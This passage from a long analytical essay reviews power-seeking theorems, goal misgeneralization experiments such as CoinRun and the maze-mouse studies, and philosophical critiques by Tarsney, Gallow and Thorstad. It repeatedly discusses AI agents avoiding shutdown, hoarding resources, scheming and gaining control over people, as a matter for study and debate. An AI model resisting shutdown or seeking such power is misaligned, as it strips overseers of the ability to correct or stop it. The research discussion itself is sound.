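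The short-sighted agent, which looks only one step ahead, also has a goal without being retargetable. If it assigns zero value to the waiting state, it takes the candy no matter how we rearrange three positive values among the final outcomes. If it looked two steps ahead, it would be 2-fold retargetable.

So retargetability is a condition under which a certain kind of counting argument works, not the missing definition of a competent, goal-directed agent. Goal-directed agents meet the condition if people can change their goals and the agents can reach the outcomes their new goals favour. Both depend on how people build the agents, and neither follows from an agent pursuing its present goal well.

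### Whether useful training methods are retargetable

Turner and Tadepalli answer the objection that their condition has little to do with real agents by arguing that a training method is useful because people can use it to get many different things done. A method that could only produce room-cleaning robots would be much less useful than one that could also produce cooks and drivers. If researchers succeed in making general methods, those methods will be retargetable over outcomes, and the theorem will apply to them. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, also describes useful training processes as often retargetable.

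Turner and Tadepalli give the example of an agent that gets a reward of 1 for being in a game's first state and nothing anywhere else. Any reasonable learner will stay put. If the agent is instead rewarded only in the state where the player has finished the game, a learner that explored enough would finish it, but most methods available in 2022 couldn't do so with such a sparse reward. They thought that real trained agents likewise didn't resist their designers because they couldn't learn such complicated behaviour, and that a more capable training method would remove this protection.

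The first half of this reply is convincing. If no change of reward can get a learner out of the first room, nobody can use it for anything that requires leaving that room. Good general methods must therefore respond to their settings to some extent, and counting on them to stay as limited as DQN would be unwise.

But the theorem requires particular rearrangements to work for every setting that favours shutdown, including settings nobody would ever choose. People want a method to work for the tasks they care about, which are a tiny and unusual selection of all possible reward functions. A method might train excellent cleaners, cooks and drivers and still learn nothing from a reward that looks like random noise. Turner and Tadepalli note that competent policies are easier to train with compact rewards, such as a fixed number of points per item, than with arbitrary values for each screen.

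The theorem partly allows for this. Its second condition lets us consider only the settings that people might use, provided that the rearranged settings are also among them. If the designers would only use settings in which shutdown has the highest value, no swap produces another setting they would use, and we can't use the theorem to predict what their agents will do.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises the general form of this objection, which he calls "designer neutrality". We want to know what will happen given the choices that designers make, and a count of all possible rewards shows at most that they need to choose with some care. Choosing well may be hard, but that needs its own argument. He directed this objection at the original theorems, and in his later paper he expects many of his remarks to carry over to the results that extend them.

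Retargetability can even be reassuring, because the flexibility that would let an accidental change of reward produce an agent that resists shutdown would also let designers produce one that accepts it. Nearly all telephone numbers belong to strangers, but most calls don't go to strangers, because callers know which number they want and can usually tell when they have the wrong one. Similarly, the proportion of bad settings matters much more if designers can't tell which settings are good or can't recognise a bad result.

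Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results don't prove that people will build dangerous agents. For example, the owners of a mapping robot might want it to protect itself if its goals match theirs. Turner later became more sceptical of counting arguments in AI safety, and in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* he rejected the prominent ones for deceptive alignment. Those arguments differ from this theorem, but both raise the question of whether the number of ways something could happen is a good guide to its probability.

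The reply also depends on an assumption about training. Swapping two rewards changes what training reinforces, but doesn't directly change what the finished agent is trying to achieve. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that a highly capable agent may pursue goals that it represents internally, and that different rewards would give it different goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would presumably alter their priorities. Their prediction that advanced training will produce power-seeking agents under most rewards depends on that speculation.

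## Goals learned in training

The theorems so far rely on counting reward functions, but a trained agent's goal is not drawn at random from them. Designers choose a reward to get particular behaviour, but the agent may end up pursuing something else.

### The coin and the wall

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and pits, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many different levels and rewarded them only for touching the coin, which was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

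In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but the intended goal does not. This differs from ordinary incompetence, such as falling into pits on unfamiliar levels. To show the difference, Langosco and colleagues applied the agents-and-devices calculation to policies on a small grid. It gave a 99.99% probability of being an agent to a policy that went to the goal's old location, and about 7% to a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere.

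An agent's score can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in this way still got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it 55.50% of the time just by running into it.

It isn't obvious what the agents had learned instead. "Go right" and "go to the wall" fit the training levels equally well, so Langosco and colleagues tested the agent with a wall it could pass through. It kept going in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. But the network's critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. Someone who took the critic's estimates as the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that it would stop at the wall.

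Another of their experiments is closer to power-seeking. The agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so another key was always useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Half the keys were useless to it, so this was not instrumental reasoning. Training seems to have made the agent pursue keys for their own sake, rather than as a means to open chests. The power-seeking theorems don't describe this route to hoarding resources.

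### Counting the goals that fit

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to prove that agents would still tend to avoid shutdown after training had narrowed down their goals, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define a **training-compatible goal** as a reward function for which the trained agent's action is optimal in every state it visited during training. For the CoinRun agent, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both compatible. So is a goal that matches them on the training levels but rewards jumping on the spot whenever the coin is anywhere other than the end.

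Suppose the agent is in a state it never visited in training. One action shuts it down permanently. The others keep it running and lead to more unvisited states, some of which are *recurrent*, meaning the agent can keep returning to them. The agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it receives a recurrent state's reward on every visit.

Let V be the expected number of visits if the agent heads for a recurrent state and keeps returning, with later visits discounted. If it can arrive after k steps and then stay put,

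V = γᵏ⁻¹ / (1 − γ)

At a discount rate of 0.9, V is 10 for a state one step away, and it stays above 1 for states up to 22 steps away. The proof uses only states for which V is greater than 1:

1. Take a compatible goal for which shutdown is best. Its single reward must be at least V times the reward of any such recurrent state, so it is the larger of the two.
2. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect the larger reward again and again by staying on, so shutdown is no longer best.
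3. The agent visited neither state in training, so the new goal should still be compatible.
4. Repeat this with each of the n recurrent states. Every goal that favours shutdown then has n different counterparts that favour staying on.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem on retargetability implies that, in every orbit, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown or are indifferent, where n is the number of suitable states. With nine such states, that is at least 90%. As the agent becomes more far-sighted, more states qualify and this minimum share rises.

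Shutdown is at a greater disadvantage here than in the candy diagram, where the final outcomes all last forever. If shutdown gives a reward once and a recurrent state gives one repeatedly, staying on gives more reward overall, even when the two rewards are equal.

### What the proof assumes

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions, and their definitions and proofs contain several more.

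| Assumption | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The agent learns a goal that a reward function over states can express, and acts optimally for it | A collection of habits may have no rewards to swap |
| The agent's behaviour in training was optimal for that goal | Otherwise its goal is not in the set |
| All compatible goals are equally likely | A large majority of goals could have a small share of the probability |
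| There are finitely many states and actions | The proof counts rearrangements of a finite list |
| No reward is negative | Shutdown could be the best way to avoid further losses |
| V is greater than 1 for at least one recurrent state | Otherwise the swap may not change the agent's choice |
| The shutdown action always works, and its final state never occurred in training | Training might otherwise limit how much reward shutdown can have |
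| The agent can be sure of reaching the recurrent states | A risky route lowers the expected number of visits |
| The agent can't get from the new state to any state it visited in training | Swapping the rewards of those states could make the goal incompatible |

The assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely can't be true, because the rewards have no upper limit and no uniform distribution exists over an unlimited range. This is easy to fix, since the argument requires only that the members of each orbit be equally likely.

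The requirement that rewards never be negative excludes some common training set-ups. Designers often penalize an agent for taking too long. For example, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, deducted 0.1 for almost every step through a maze. An agent that learned to dislike every step and expected nothing good later would have good reason to accept shutdown.

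### An unused door

Step 3 of the proof has a gap. The rewards of unvisited states can't change what the agent earned in training, but they can change what it *should have done* there. Consider this environment:

```
familiar room --> new room --> shutdown  (pays once)
 (can stay)               \--> garden    (can stay)
```

In training, the agent always stayed in the familiar room. Suppose its goal gives a reward of 2 for each step there, 0 for the new room, 10 for shutdown and 0.1 for each step in the garden. At a discount rate of 0.9, the future rewards from staying are worth 18, while walking out and shutting down is worth 8.1. Staying is optimal, so the goal is compatible with training, but in the new room it favours shutdown.

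Swapping the rewards for shutdown and the garden makes walking out to the garden worth 81, so an agent with this new goal should have left the familiar room during training. The agent stayed, so the new goal is not compatible with its behavior in training.

This example meets all the table's conditions on the environment and the rewards. There is one suitable recurrent state, the garden, so by the theorem at most half of the compatible goals should favour shutdown. But of the 24 ways to assign the four rewards to the four states, ten are compatible with the agent's behaviour. Six of those ten favour shutdown, so the theorem is false as stated.

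We can repair it by also requiring that the agent had no way in training to reach the states whose rewards we swap. This is reasonable when people put an agent into a separate environment, as in CoinRun, where no move on a training level can turn it into a level where the coin started somewhere else. It is less reasonable when the agent's own actions take it from familiar situations to unfamiliar ones. If such an agent knew about the garden and never went there, that is evidence that it doesn't value the garden much.

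The repaired theorem also excludes deceptive alignment, because an agent can gain from deceiving its trainers only if its actions in training affect which later states it reaches.

### What reward does to a network

Turner objects to the assumptions about goals rather than to the swap. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he considers policy-gradient methods, a common family of training methods that includes the one Langosco and colleagues used for CoinRun. These methods use reward to make some actions more likely in similar situations, which doesn't automatically make reward the agent's goal.

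Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The computations active in the robot's network at those moments are mostly about trash and bins, so the button reinforces those computations. The robot may later discover that the button changes its behaviour, but it has never acted to get the button pressed and has no obvious reason to press it. If it cares about clearing up trash, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so could make it care about the button instead.

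Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but this alone doesn't imply that they will want reward. Turner argues that training selects equally for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the target is always the only red object, selecting agents for getting reward also selects them for reaching red objects. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people mostly want other things. Training could still produce agents that seek reward, and Turner has since come to think this more likely, because language models already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins.

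In an online discussion with Krakovna, Turner acknowledged that her result with Kramar doesn't assume that agents want their training reward. He objected to the assumption that the learned goal is a random draw from the goals compatible with training. His evidence was a network that had learned to steer a mouse to cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in a five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, a compatible goal can reward anything, such as standing in the bottom left corner, and very few compatible goals would send the mouse to the top right or to the cheese. The network tended to send it to one or the other, as Turner had predicted by asking what had accompanied reward in training.

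He also doubted that the network was maximising any fixed reward function, because the pull of the cheese seemed to depend on where the mouse was. By then he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the power-seeking theorems.

Krakovna replied that we can predict shutdown avoidance without knowing an agent's behaviour in detail, and that the compatible set was never meant to predict those details. She regarded motivations built from things that accompanied reward as training-compatible goals in a broad sense, and expected agents with such motivations to seek power as well. She said the result was about standard reinforcement learning, not language models, and she found Turner's alternative too vague to test against hers. Another participant pointed out that a policy can be optimal for a reward function without the network storing a reward function.

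That last point is correct, since the proof depends only on what the agent does. But Turner is right about the random draw. The 90% figure comes from treating every rearrangement of the rewards as equally likely, and this assumption did badly in the maze, where it was testable. Krakovna's broader expectation may still be right. Turner also expected instrumental convergence from agents with the kind of goals he described, but thought her theorem gave no valid argument for it. An agent that has learned to go right does have a reason to avoid an off switch until it reaches the end of the level, and we can work that out from that goal alone.

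### Is counting goals evidence of anything?

A similar dispute concerns *scheming*, or deceptive alignment aimed at gaining power later. One argument for expecting it is that a huge variety of goals would give a system a reason to scheme, whereas few would make it behave well for the right reasons. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) replied that an argument of the same form leads to a plainly false conclusion.

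Networks trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition, out of 100 million possible pairs, learn to add. Yet the number of functions that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and almost none of those functions get even half of the other sums right. Someone who predicted a network's behavior by counting functions would therefore wrongly expect it to fail on new sums. Researchers have deliberately produced networks that fit their training data and fail on everything else, but ordinary training doesn't produce them.

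Belrose and Pope argue that the case for expecting scheming wrongly relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them. Without that principle, they see little reason to expect scheming, and they put the chance that it will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Evan Hubinger, the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, answered that they should have counted parameter settings instead of functions. Training adjusts a network's parameters, and many settings can produce the same function. A simple function needs few parameters and the rest can vary freely, so far more settings produce it than produce a complicated function. If we count settings, it is no longer surprising that a network learns to add. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, likewise considers counting and simplicity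 two ways of making the same argument.

Counting can work this way in principle, but using it requires knowing how many parameter settings lead to each goal, and nobody in this exchange had worked that out for a real network. One of the essay's two authors also doubted that Hubinger's reasoning, which was about idealised computer programs, applied to neural networks.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) takes a position in between. It compares counting goals to Bertrand's paradox, in which we inscribe an equilateral triangle in a circle and then draw a random line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose the line's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint. Counts of goals likewise depend on how we describe the goals. In the discussion, the essay's author accepts that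 such counts provide some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how training works.

The theorem about compatible goals has the same weakness. Suppose the nine recurrent states are nine views of one garden. If goals can assign a separate value to each view, staying on is at least as good as shutting down under at least 90% of them. If the agent's goal can only be about the garden as a whole, there is only one swap instead of nine, and the guarantee drops to 50%.

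Even if nine in ten possible goals don't favour shutdown, training could easily reverse that ratio. If it made each goal that favours shutdown 81 times as likely as each goal that doesn't, nine agents in ten would accept shutdown. The bias that lets networks learn addition is far stronger than that, but it works because the training examples point to addition. If an agent's training never involves shutdown, nothing in it points so clearly towards accepting shutdown.

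### Which goals training favours

Experiments suggest that a little variety in training can greatly affect which goal an agent learns. In CoinRun, agents became much more likely to go for the coin when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues placed coins only in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent still learned to collect them anywhere. Many bizarre goals would also have fitted the training levels, but the agents didn't learn them.

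*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proved that training can produce a policy with the wrong goal even when it includes rare situations where that goal and the intended one conflict. Suppose a mouse should look for cheese, and the cheese is in the corner of the maze 99% of the time. If each maze is worth at most 1 point, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average score could therefore produce this mouse. The theorem doesn't establish how often this will happen.

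The example also raises a problem for the training-compatible set, which excludes some goals that imperfect training can produce. "Go to the corner" is one such goal, because running to the corner isn't optimal in the other 1% of mazes. Langosco and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the position of the cheese within a region near the corner. The mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

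Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary choose the training levels, looking for those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. They prove that if an agent's largest shortfall is within ε of the smallest achievable, the agent is also within ε of optimal on any mixture of the available levels. In their experiments, methods based on this idea were more reliable than ordinary training, though they sometimes failed. Designers must be able to create situations that reveal whether the agent has learned the wrong goal, and to reward the right behaviour in them. For shutdown, they would need to give the agent realistic opportunities to resist.

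Brown and Young studied what agents come to prefer when training doesn't determine the preference. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Most of the agents were then trained again on a different object. Afterwards, each agent faced mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. These objects included a colour and shapes that the agent had never seen.

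The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score, as in chess ratings, using three quarters of an agent's pairings. The scores correctly predicted which object it would choose more often in 89.7% of the others. The preferences also depended on the agent's history:

- Agents tended to care more about an object's shape than its colour.
- Features from the first round kept their value after the second, even if the second object didn't share them.
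- If the two objects had a feature in common, its value grew, and the new object's other feature gained less than it would have otherwise.

Brown and Young then built a model that simulates training with only ten changing numbers, one for each colour or shape, although the networks had 4.8 million parameters. They fitted it to agents with one round of training, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. If agents drew goals at random from those compatible with their training, we could not use training on a red cross to predict a choice between a green cross and a blue ring.

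These are small networks in mazes, and none had a chance to avoid shutdown. The preference for shape may not be general. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem or a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape in that experiment.

For more advanced systems, the evidence is mostly theoretical. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) proposes assessing a motivation by how far the actions it causes in training would increase its influence on the finished system. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes three kinds of motivation that score highest on this measure. A system might want that influence itself, or something closely tied to it, such as reward. It might be a schemer, which wants something that the influence would bring. Or it might have a mix of other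 motivations that together happen to produce the best-scoring behaviour.

All three kinds of system could behave identically in training and still respond differently when someone tries to switch them off. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) adds that the model leaves out how a system's motivations might change as it reflects on them. We therefore can't predict from selection by score which kind of system training will produce. To predict that, we would need to know which motivations a network acquires most easily, and Brown and Young's measurements cover only coloured shapes in a maze.

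## What "most goals" and "more power" allow us to predict

Nobody has measured the goals that advanced systems develop the way Brown and Young measured the preferences of their maze agents. Predictions about advanced systems therefore rely partly on what holds for most possible goals, which requires two premises. The first is that a tendency across possible goals tells us something about an actual agent. The second is that we can work out which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. Philosophers have tested both premises, and the second is easier to make precise.

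### Ranking options by power

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, which branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A plan for getting through the tree gives each outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls this list of probabilities a lottery. At each point in the tree, the agent has a set of lotteries to choose from. After waiting in the candy diagram, for instance, it can choose chocolate for certain, a hug for certain, or any lottery between the two by tossing a weighted coin.

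This framework assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will keep doing so with the same utilities. Unlike the theorems about reward functions, it doesn't assume that the agent adds up discounted rewards.

To represent our ignorance of the agent's goal, Tarsney draws its utility function at random from a distribution that meets three conditions:

- **Symmetry:** swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally likely utility function.
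- **Regularity:** the distribution rules out no region of possible utility functions in advance.
- **Non-uniformity:** the agent is almost certain to like some outcomes more than others.

The distribution can otherwise take any form. Suppose the agent has two paths, and a ranking puts one above the other. The ranking is *weakly* convergent if, for every distribution that meets the conditions, the agent is at least as likely to take the higher path as the lower one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to take the higher path for every such distribution, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent takes it with probability 1 for every such distribution.

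Tarsney tries out four definitions of power.

| Definition | Position A gives more power than position B if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | A offers every lottery that B offers, and every slight variation on each | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after we rename the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after we rename the outcomes | Strict |

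Inclusion applies to a choice between "chocolate" and "chocolate or a hug". Half of all agents prefer the hug, so they choose the larger set. The other half prefer chocolate, which is in both sets, so they choose either set with equal probability. Overall, agents choose the larger set 75% of the time.

Interiority gives a stronger result because every agent gains something. Whatever lottery an agent would choose in the weaker position, in the stronger position it can move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power might have this effect, if they make an agent better at pursuing any goal it sets itself.

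Permuted inclusion covers more cases, such as "candy" against "chocolate or a hug", but it doesn't guarantee that most agents favour the more powerful position. Suppose the upper path leads to candy, chocolate and a hug with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The lower path offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping candy and chocolate turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower two, so the lower path gives more power. But agents that prefer candy to chocolate go up and those that prefer chocolate go down, and the two kinds are equally common, because the extra lottery only helps agents that would have gone down anyway.

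Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, warns that such results can be too easy to get. An ability is always worth having if getting it requires no sacrifice, but the same is true of birthday candles, and nobody concludes from this that superintelligent machines will collect them.

Tarsney has two answers. His results imply that an agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will accept some risk to reach it, if the risk is small enough. His definitions also cover some items on Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can usually get whatever its death would have led to by doing nothing, so survival usually offers at least the lotteries that death does. Free information can't shrink the set of available lotteries either, since the agent can ignore it. But Tarsney grants that real choices rarely fit inclusion or interiority, because almost every action rules out something that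 another would have left open.

### Options that no ranking covers

A ranking that covered every pair of options would be useful, but Tarsney proves that none can be even weakly convergent. His proof works for any number of outcomes, and we can illustrate it with candy, chocolate and a hug as the outcomes.

The agent must choose between two machines. The *veto* machine lets the agent rule out one of three outcomes, then picks one of the other two with equal probability. The *boost* machine lets the agent name a favourite, then picks it with probability 3/5 and each of the others with probability 1/5. Which machine gives the agent more power?

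| The agent's utilities | Value of the veto | Value of the boost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 4/5 | Veto |
| One outcome worth 1, two worth 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 | Boost |

Whether an agent would rather veto the worst outcome or have a better chance of the best one depends on how much it values the remaining outcome. If the best outcome is worth 1, the worst 0 and the remaining one b, the veto is better whenever b is more than 1/3.

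Each agent makes the same choice however we rearrange its utilities among the outcomes, so the goals in some orbits all favour the veto and the goals in others all favour the boost. To predict the choice, we therefore need to know how common each kind of agent is. If each utility is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others, two thirds of agents choose the veto. Under a distribution in which most agents are hard to please, most choose the boost, and Tarsney's conditions still hold.

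So the premise that we can rank options by power without knowing the goal holds only for some pairs of options. Real choices are often like the one between the two machines. A company deciding whether to insure its factory or fund a risky invention is choosing between protection from the worst outcomes and a better chance of the best ones. We can't tell which option gives the company more power until we know something about its aims.

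### When nearly absolute power is within reach

Tarsney thinks the gaps in the ranking matter less if an agent has a good chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is worth more to an expected-utility maximiser, even one that is easily satisfied. Nobody could have absolute power in practice, but nearly absolute power is worth nearly as much.

Suppose candy, chocolate and a hug are equally likely, and the agent can make a bid for complete control over which one it gets. If the bid fails, it gets its worst outcome. With utilities of 1, b and 0, doing nothing is worth (1 + b)/3, and a bid that succeeds with probability p is worth p. The agent should therefore make the bid if

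p > (1 + b)/3

An agent that is very hard to please should bid if its chance of success is above one third, while one that is very easy to please should bid only if it is above two thirds. At 70%, every agent should bid, and we can predict this without knowing its goal.

The prediction weakens if the agent already has good prospects. If it can count on its second-best outcome, which it values at 0.9, it should bid only if its chance of success is above 90%. Tarsney likewise expects instrumental convergence to be less useful for predicting how agents behave in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like total control, and where pursuing power is risky and rules out a quiet private life.

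How worrying Tarsney's results are therefore depends partly on how powerful future agents will be relative to everyone else. He notes that precision may not matter much for safety, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be bad enough.

### Three biases in random desires

Gallow also studies an agent with random desires, which he calls Sia, but reaches a less alarming conclusion. He randomly draws a value for each way the world could turn out. Each value has the same average and is equally likely to fall above or below it by any given amount. The values are also independent, so we can't infer how much Sia likes one world from how much it likes another.

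Gallow proves that the odds are exactly even for a one-off choice between two actions, however dramatic the actions are. This is compatible with Tarsney's results, because a one-off action leads to a single lottery with no further choices. Gallow finds three biases when there are more than two actions or a sequence of choices.

**Sia tends to choose actions that leave less to chance.** An uncertain action mixes good worlds with bad ones, so its expected utility is usually middling. A more predictable action is more likely to be the best of the bunch, and also more likely to be the worst. If the values follow a normal distribution, the spread of an action's expected utility is proportional to

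√( P₁² + P₂² + P₃² + … )

where the Ps are the probabilities of the worlds it could lead to. The square root is 1 for an action with a certain result and about 0.71 for a coin toss. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration with three actions, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

**Sia tends to keep its desires.** Suppose it can keep them and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it take the first prize. Keeping its desires leaves two possible outcomes, and Sia can choose the one it presently prefers. Changing them leaves only a third. If its present values for the three outcomes come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two thirds of the time, by the same arithmetic that favours waiting in the candy diagram. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental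 rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Even if that is right, Gallow's calculation would still describe agents that judge every option by their present desires.

**Sia tends to make choices that leave it more choices later.** In one of Gallow's examples, it can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and taking a prize ends the game. Only one plan takes today's prize, and all the others begin by waiting.

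Gallow shows that a bias towards choices that could lead to more choices can make Sia risk its own survival, even though such a bias sounds like power-seeking. Suppose Sia can stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and that it faces the same choice again if it survives. Only one plan stops at once, while many begin with a round of roulette, so if Sia is equally likely to adopt any plan, it will probably pull the trigger.

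Gallow also doesn't find that any of the three biases clearly favours getting rid of people. People might interfere with Sia's desires or reduce its choices, but they might also help it get what it wants, and dealing with them could give it more decisions to make. Trying to exterminate them might leave a lot to chance, because the result would depend on how they responded. He adds that one outcome can be more likely than another without being likely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

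### What counts as the same outcome

Much of the difference between Gallow and Tarsney comes from how they describe outcomes. Gallow thinks real agents face what he calls "grand world" decisions, in which outcomes include the agent's actions, as in the earlier example of the two buttons. Sia may then love a hug from one button and hate a hug from the other.

This would undo most of Tarsney's positive results. If outcomes record the agent's choices, the agent can't get the same lottery by two different routes, so neither position includes the other. Interiority also fails, even after renaming, because no position offers slight variations in which the agent took the other route. Only permuted inclusion can still hold, and it guarantees only that the agent is at least as likely to take the more powerful path as the other.

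Tarsney does consider agents that dislike power-seeking itself. He concedes that no goal is absolutely convergent if an agent can have an arbitrarily strong aversion to the action the goal requires. But if we know nothing about the agent, he suggests, it is as likely to like such actions as to dislike them, so the balance might still favour power. That is reasonable for a random agent, but designers who train an agent to dislike taking control aren't choosing its attitudes at random.

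Gallow's independence condition has its own problem, which is that it lets every detail of a result change its value completely. We would hardly say that a robot with such desires had the goal of delivering coffee, because a robot with that goal would value success about equally whether it used its left hand or its right. The Russian roulette example also needs such details to matter, because Sia has to care about which round it stops in. If Sia cares only about whether it lives or dies, random desires make it equally likely to play or not.

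Gallow's assumption is therefore too permissive for agents with recognisable goals, while Tarsney's strongest results hold only for agents that don't care how they reach an outcome. An agent that cares mainly about outcomes and slightly about methods falls between these cases. For that agent, a large gain in power should usually outweigh a minor dislike of the method, but a small gain may not.

### From possible goals to an actual agent

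Tarsney offers no argument that anyone will build an agent with a random goal. Thorstad argues that without a reason to expect this, the counts of goals are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, and facts about how it would act with different values don't affect its reasoning. Such facts matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with the other values.

Thorstad imagines that he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four outcomes, 18 give a crime the highest value. But that doesn't mean he came close to becoming a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more dangerous.

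This is a good argument against reading a count of goals as a probability. But we trust Thorstad with the old lady because we know a lot about how people grow up, and to trust an AI system we would need to know as much about its training. Thorstad thinks language models provide some of that knowledge. He asked GPT-4o, by his own account far from the best model, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that a model need not interpret a badly worded goal literally. It is weaker evidence of what a model would do during a long task, when the harmful step is one of many and nobody has asked about it.

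Thorstad also objects to the way the theorems represent shutdown. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem by Turner and colleagues that he examines implies that most goals favour going there. Suppose we replace the candy in the candy diagram with eight permanent places in Dreamland. Chocolate and the hug are still available after waiting, so eight goals out of ten now favour Dreamland.

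If agents would behave this way, designers have a simple way to make them harmless. Otherwise, agents would recognise that one sheep is much like another and treat Dreamland as a single outcome. Thorstad favours the second possibility, but points out that accepting it means giving up the counting of outcomes that made shutdown look unattractive.

A defender of the theorems can reply that the two cases aren't equally artificial. Many goals that people would give a machine distinguish between coffee delivered and coffee spilled, while hardly any distinguish between sheep number four and sheep number five. So we have some reason to count the outcomes of staying on separately and those of Dreamland together. But this reply relies on information about the goals people are likely to give a machine, and the counting argument was supposed to work without that information.

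Thorstad discusses two of the theorems at length and the later ones more briefly. His main objections, with the best available replies, are these:

| Result | Thorstad's objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares: an agent strips resources from regions it cares little about | Designers choose how much it cares. If they give the human region a high weight, it will bring resources in | Designers may not know how to give a trained system that weight |
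| Turner and colleagues: most goals favour keeping options open | The result concerns avoiding shutdown, and the step to taking resources from others is a conjecture | An agent that resists shutdown is already a problem |
| Turner and Tadepalli: retargetable procedures favour larger sets of outcomes | The link between reward settings and an advanced agent's inner goals needs its own argument | Turner and Tadepalli themselves call it speculation |
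| Krakovna and Kramar: most training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown | This is still a claim about shutdown and not about gaining power | Avoiding shutdown may require control over whoever can cause it |

Thorstad adds two objections to the approach. The first is that its agents are clever enough to defeat humanity, yet simple enough for a basic model of reinforcement learning to describe. The second is that they seem to lack moral understanding, although existing systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements. The first objection isn't decisive, since a utility function can summarise the choices of a very sophisticated thinker. The second depends on whether training makes an agent care about morality, because, as Thorstad himself recognises, understanding is separate from motivation. An agent could know that people disapprove of its plan and still carry it out.

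### From keeping options open to disempowering people

An agent that prefers to keep its options open may still leave humanity alone. A catastrophe requires agents to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The claim that many agents would seek that much power, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is much stronger than the claim that they would keep their options open.

He considers two ways to get from the theorems to this claim. The first is that keeping options open may require taking as many resources as possible, but Gallow's doubts about whether removing people preserves options apply here. The second is that any agent that seeks power in the formal sense may be dangerous. Thorstad replies that an agent can seek a better position to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. That is true, but POWER usually averages over a wide range of goals, and an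 agent that could achieve almost any of them would be dangerous if its real goal turned out to be bad.

One agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each would give way to anyone who asked for something else, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict begins when people want different things and won't give way, because then one person can be sure of getting their pizza only if the others can't stop it. An off switch creates this kind of conflict when an agent has a reason to stay on and its owner wants to be able to turn it off. But that conflict is only over the switch, and it takes further argument to show that the agent would seek control of the world.

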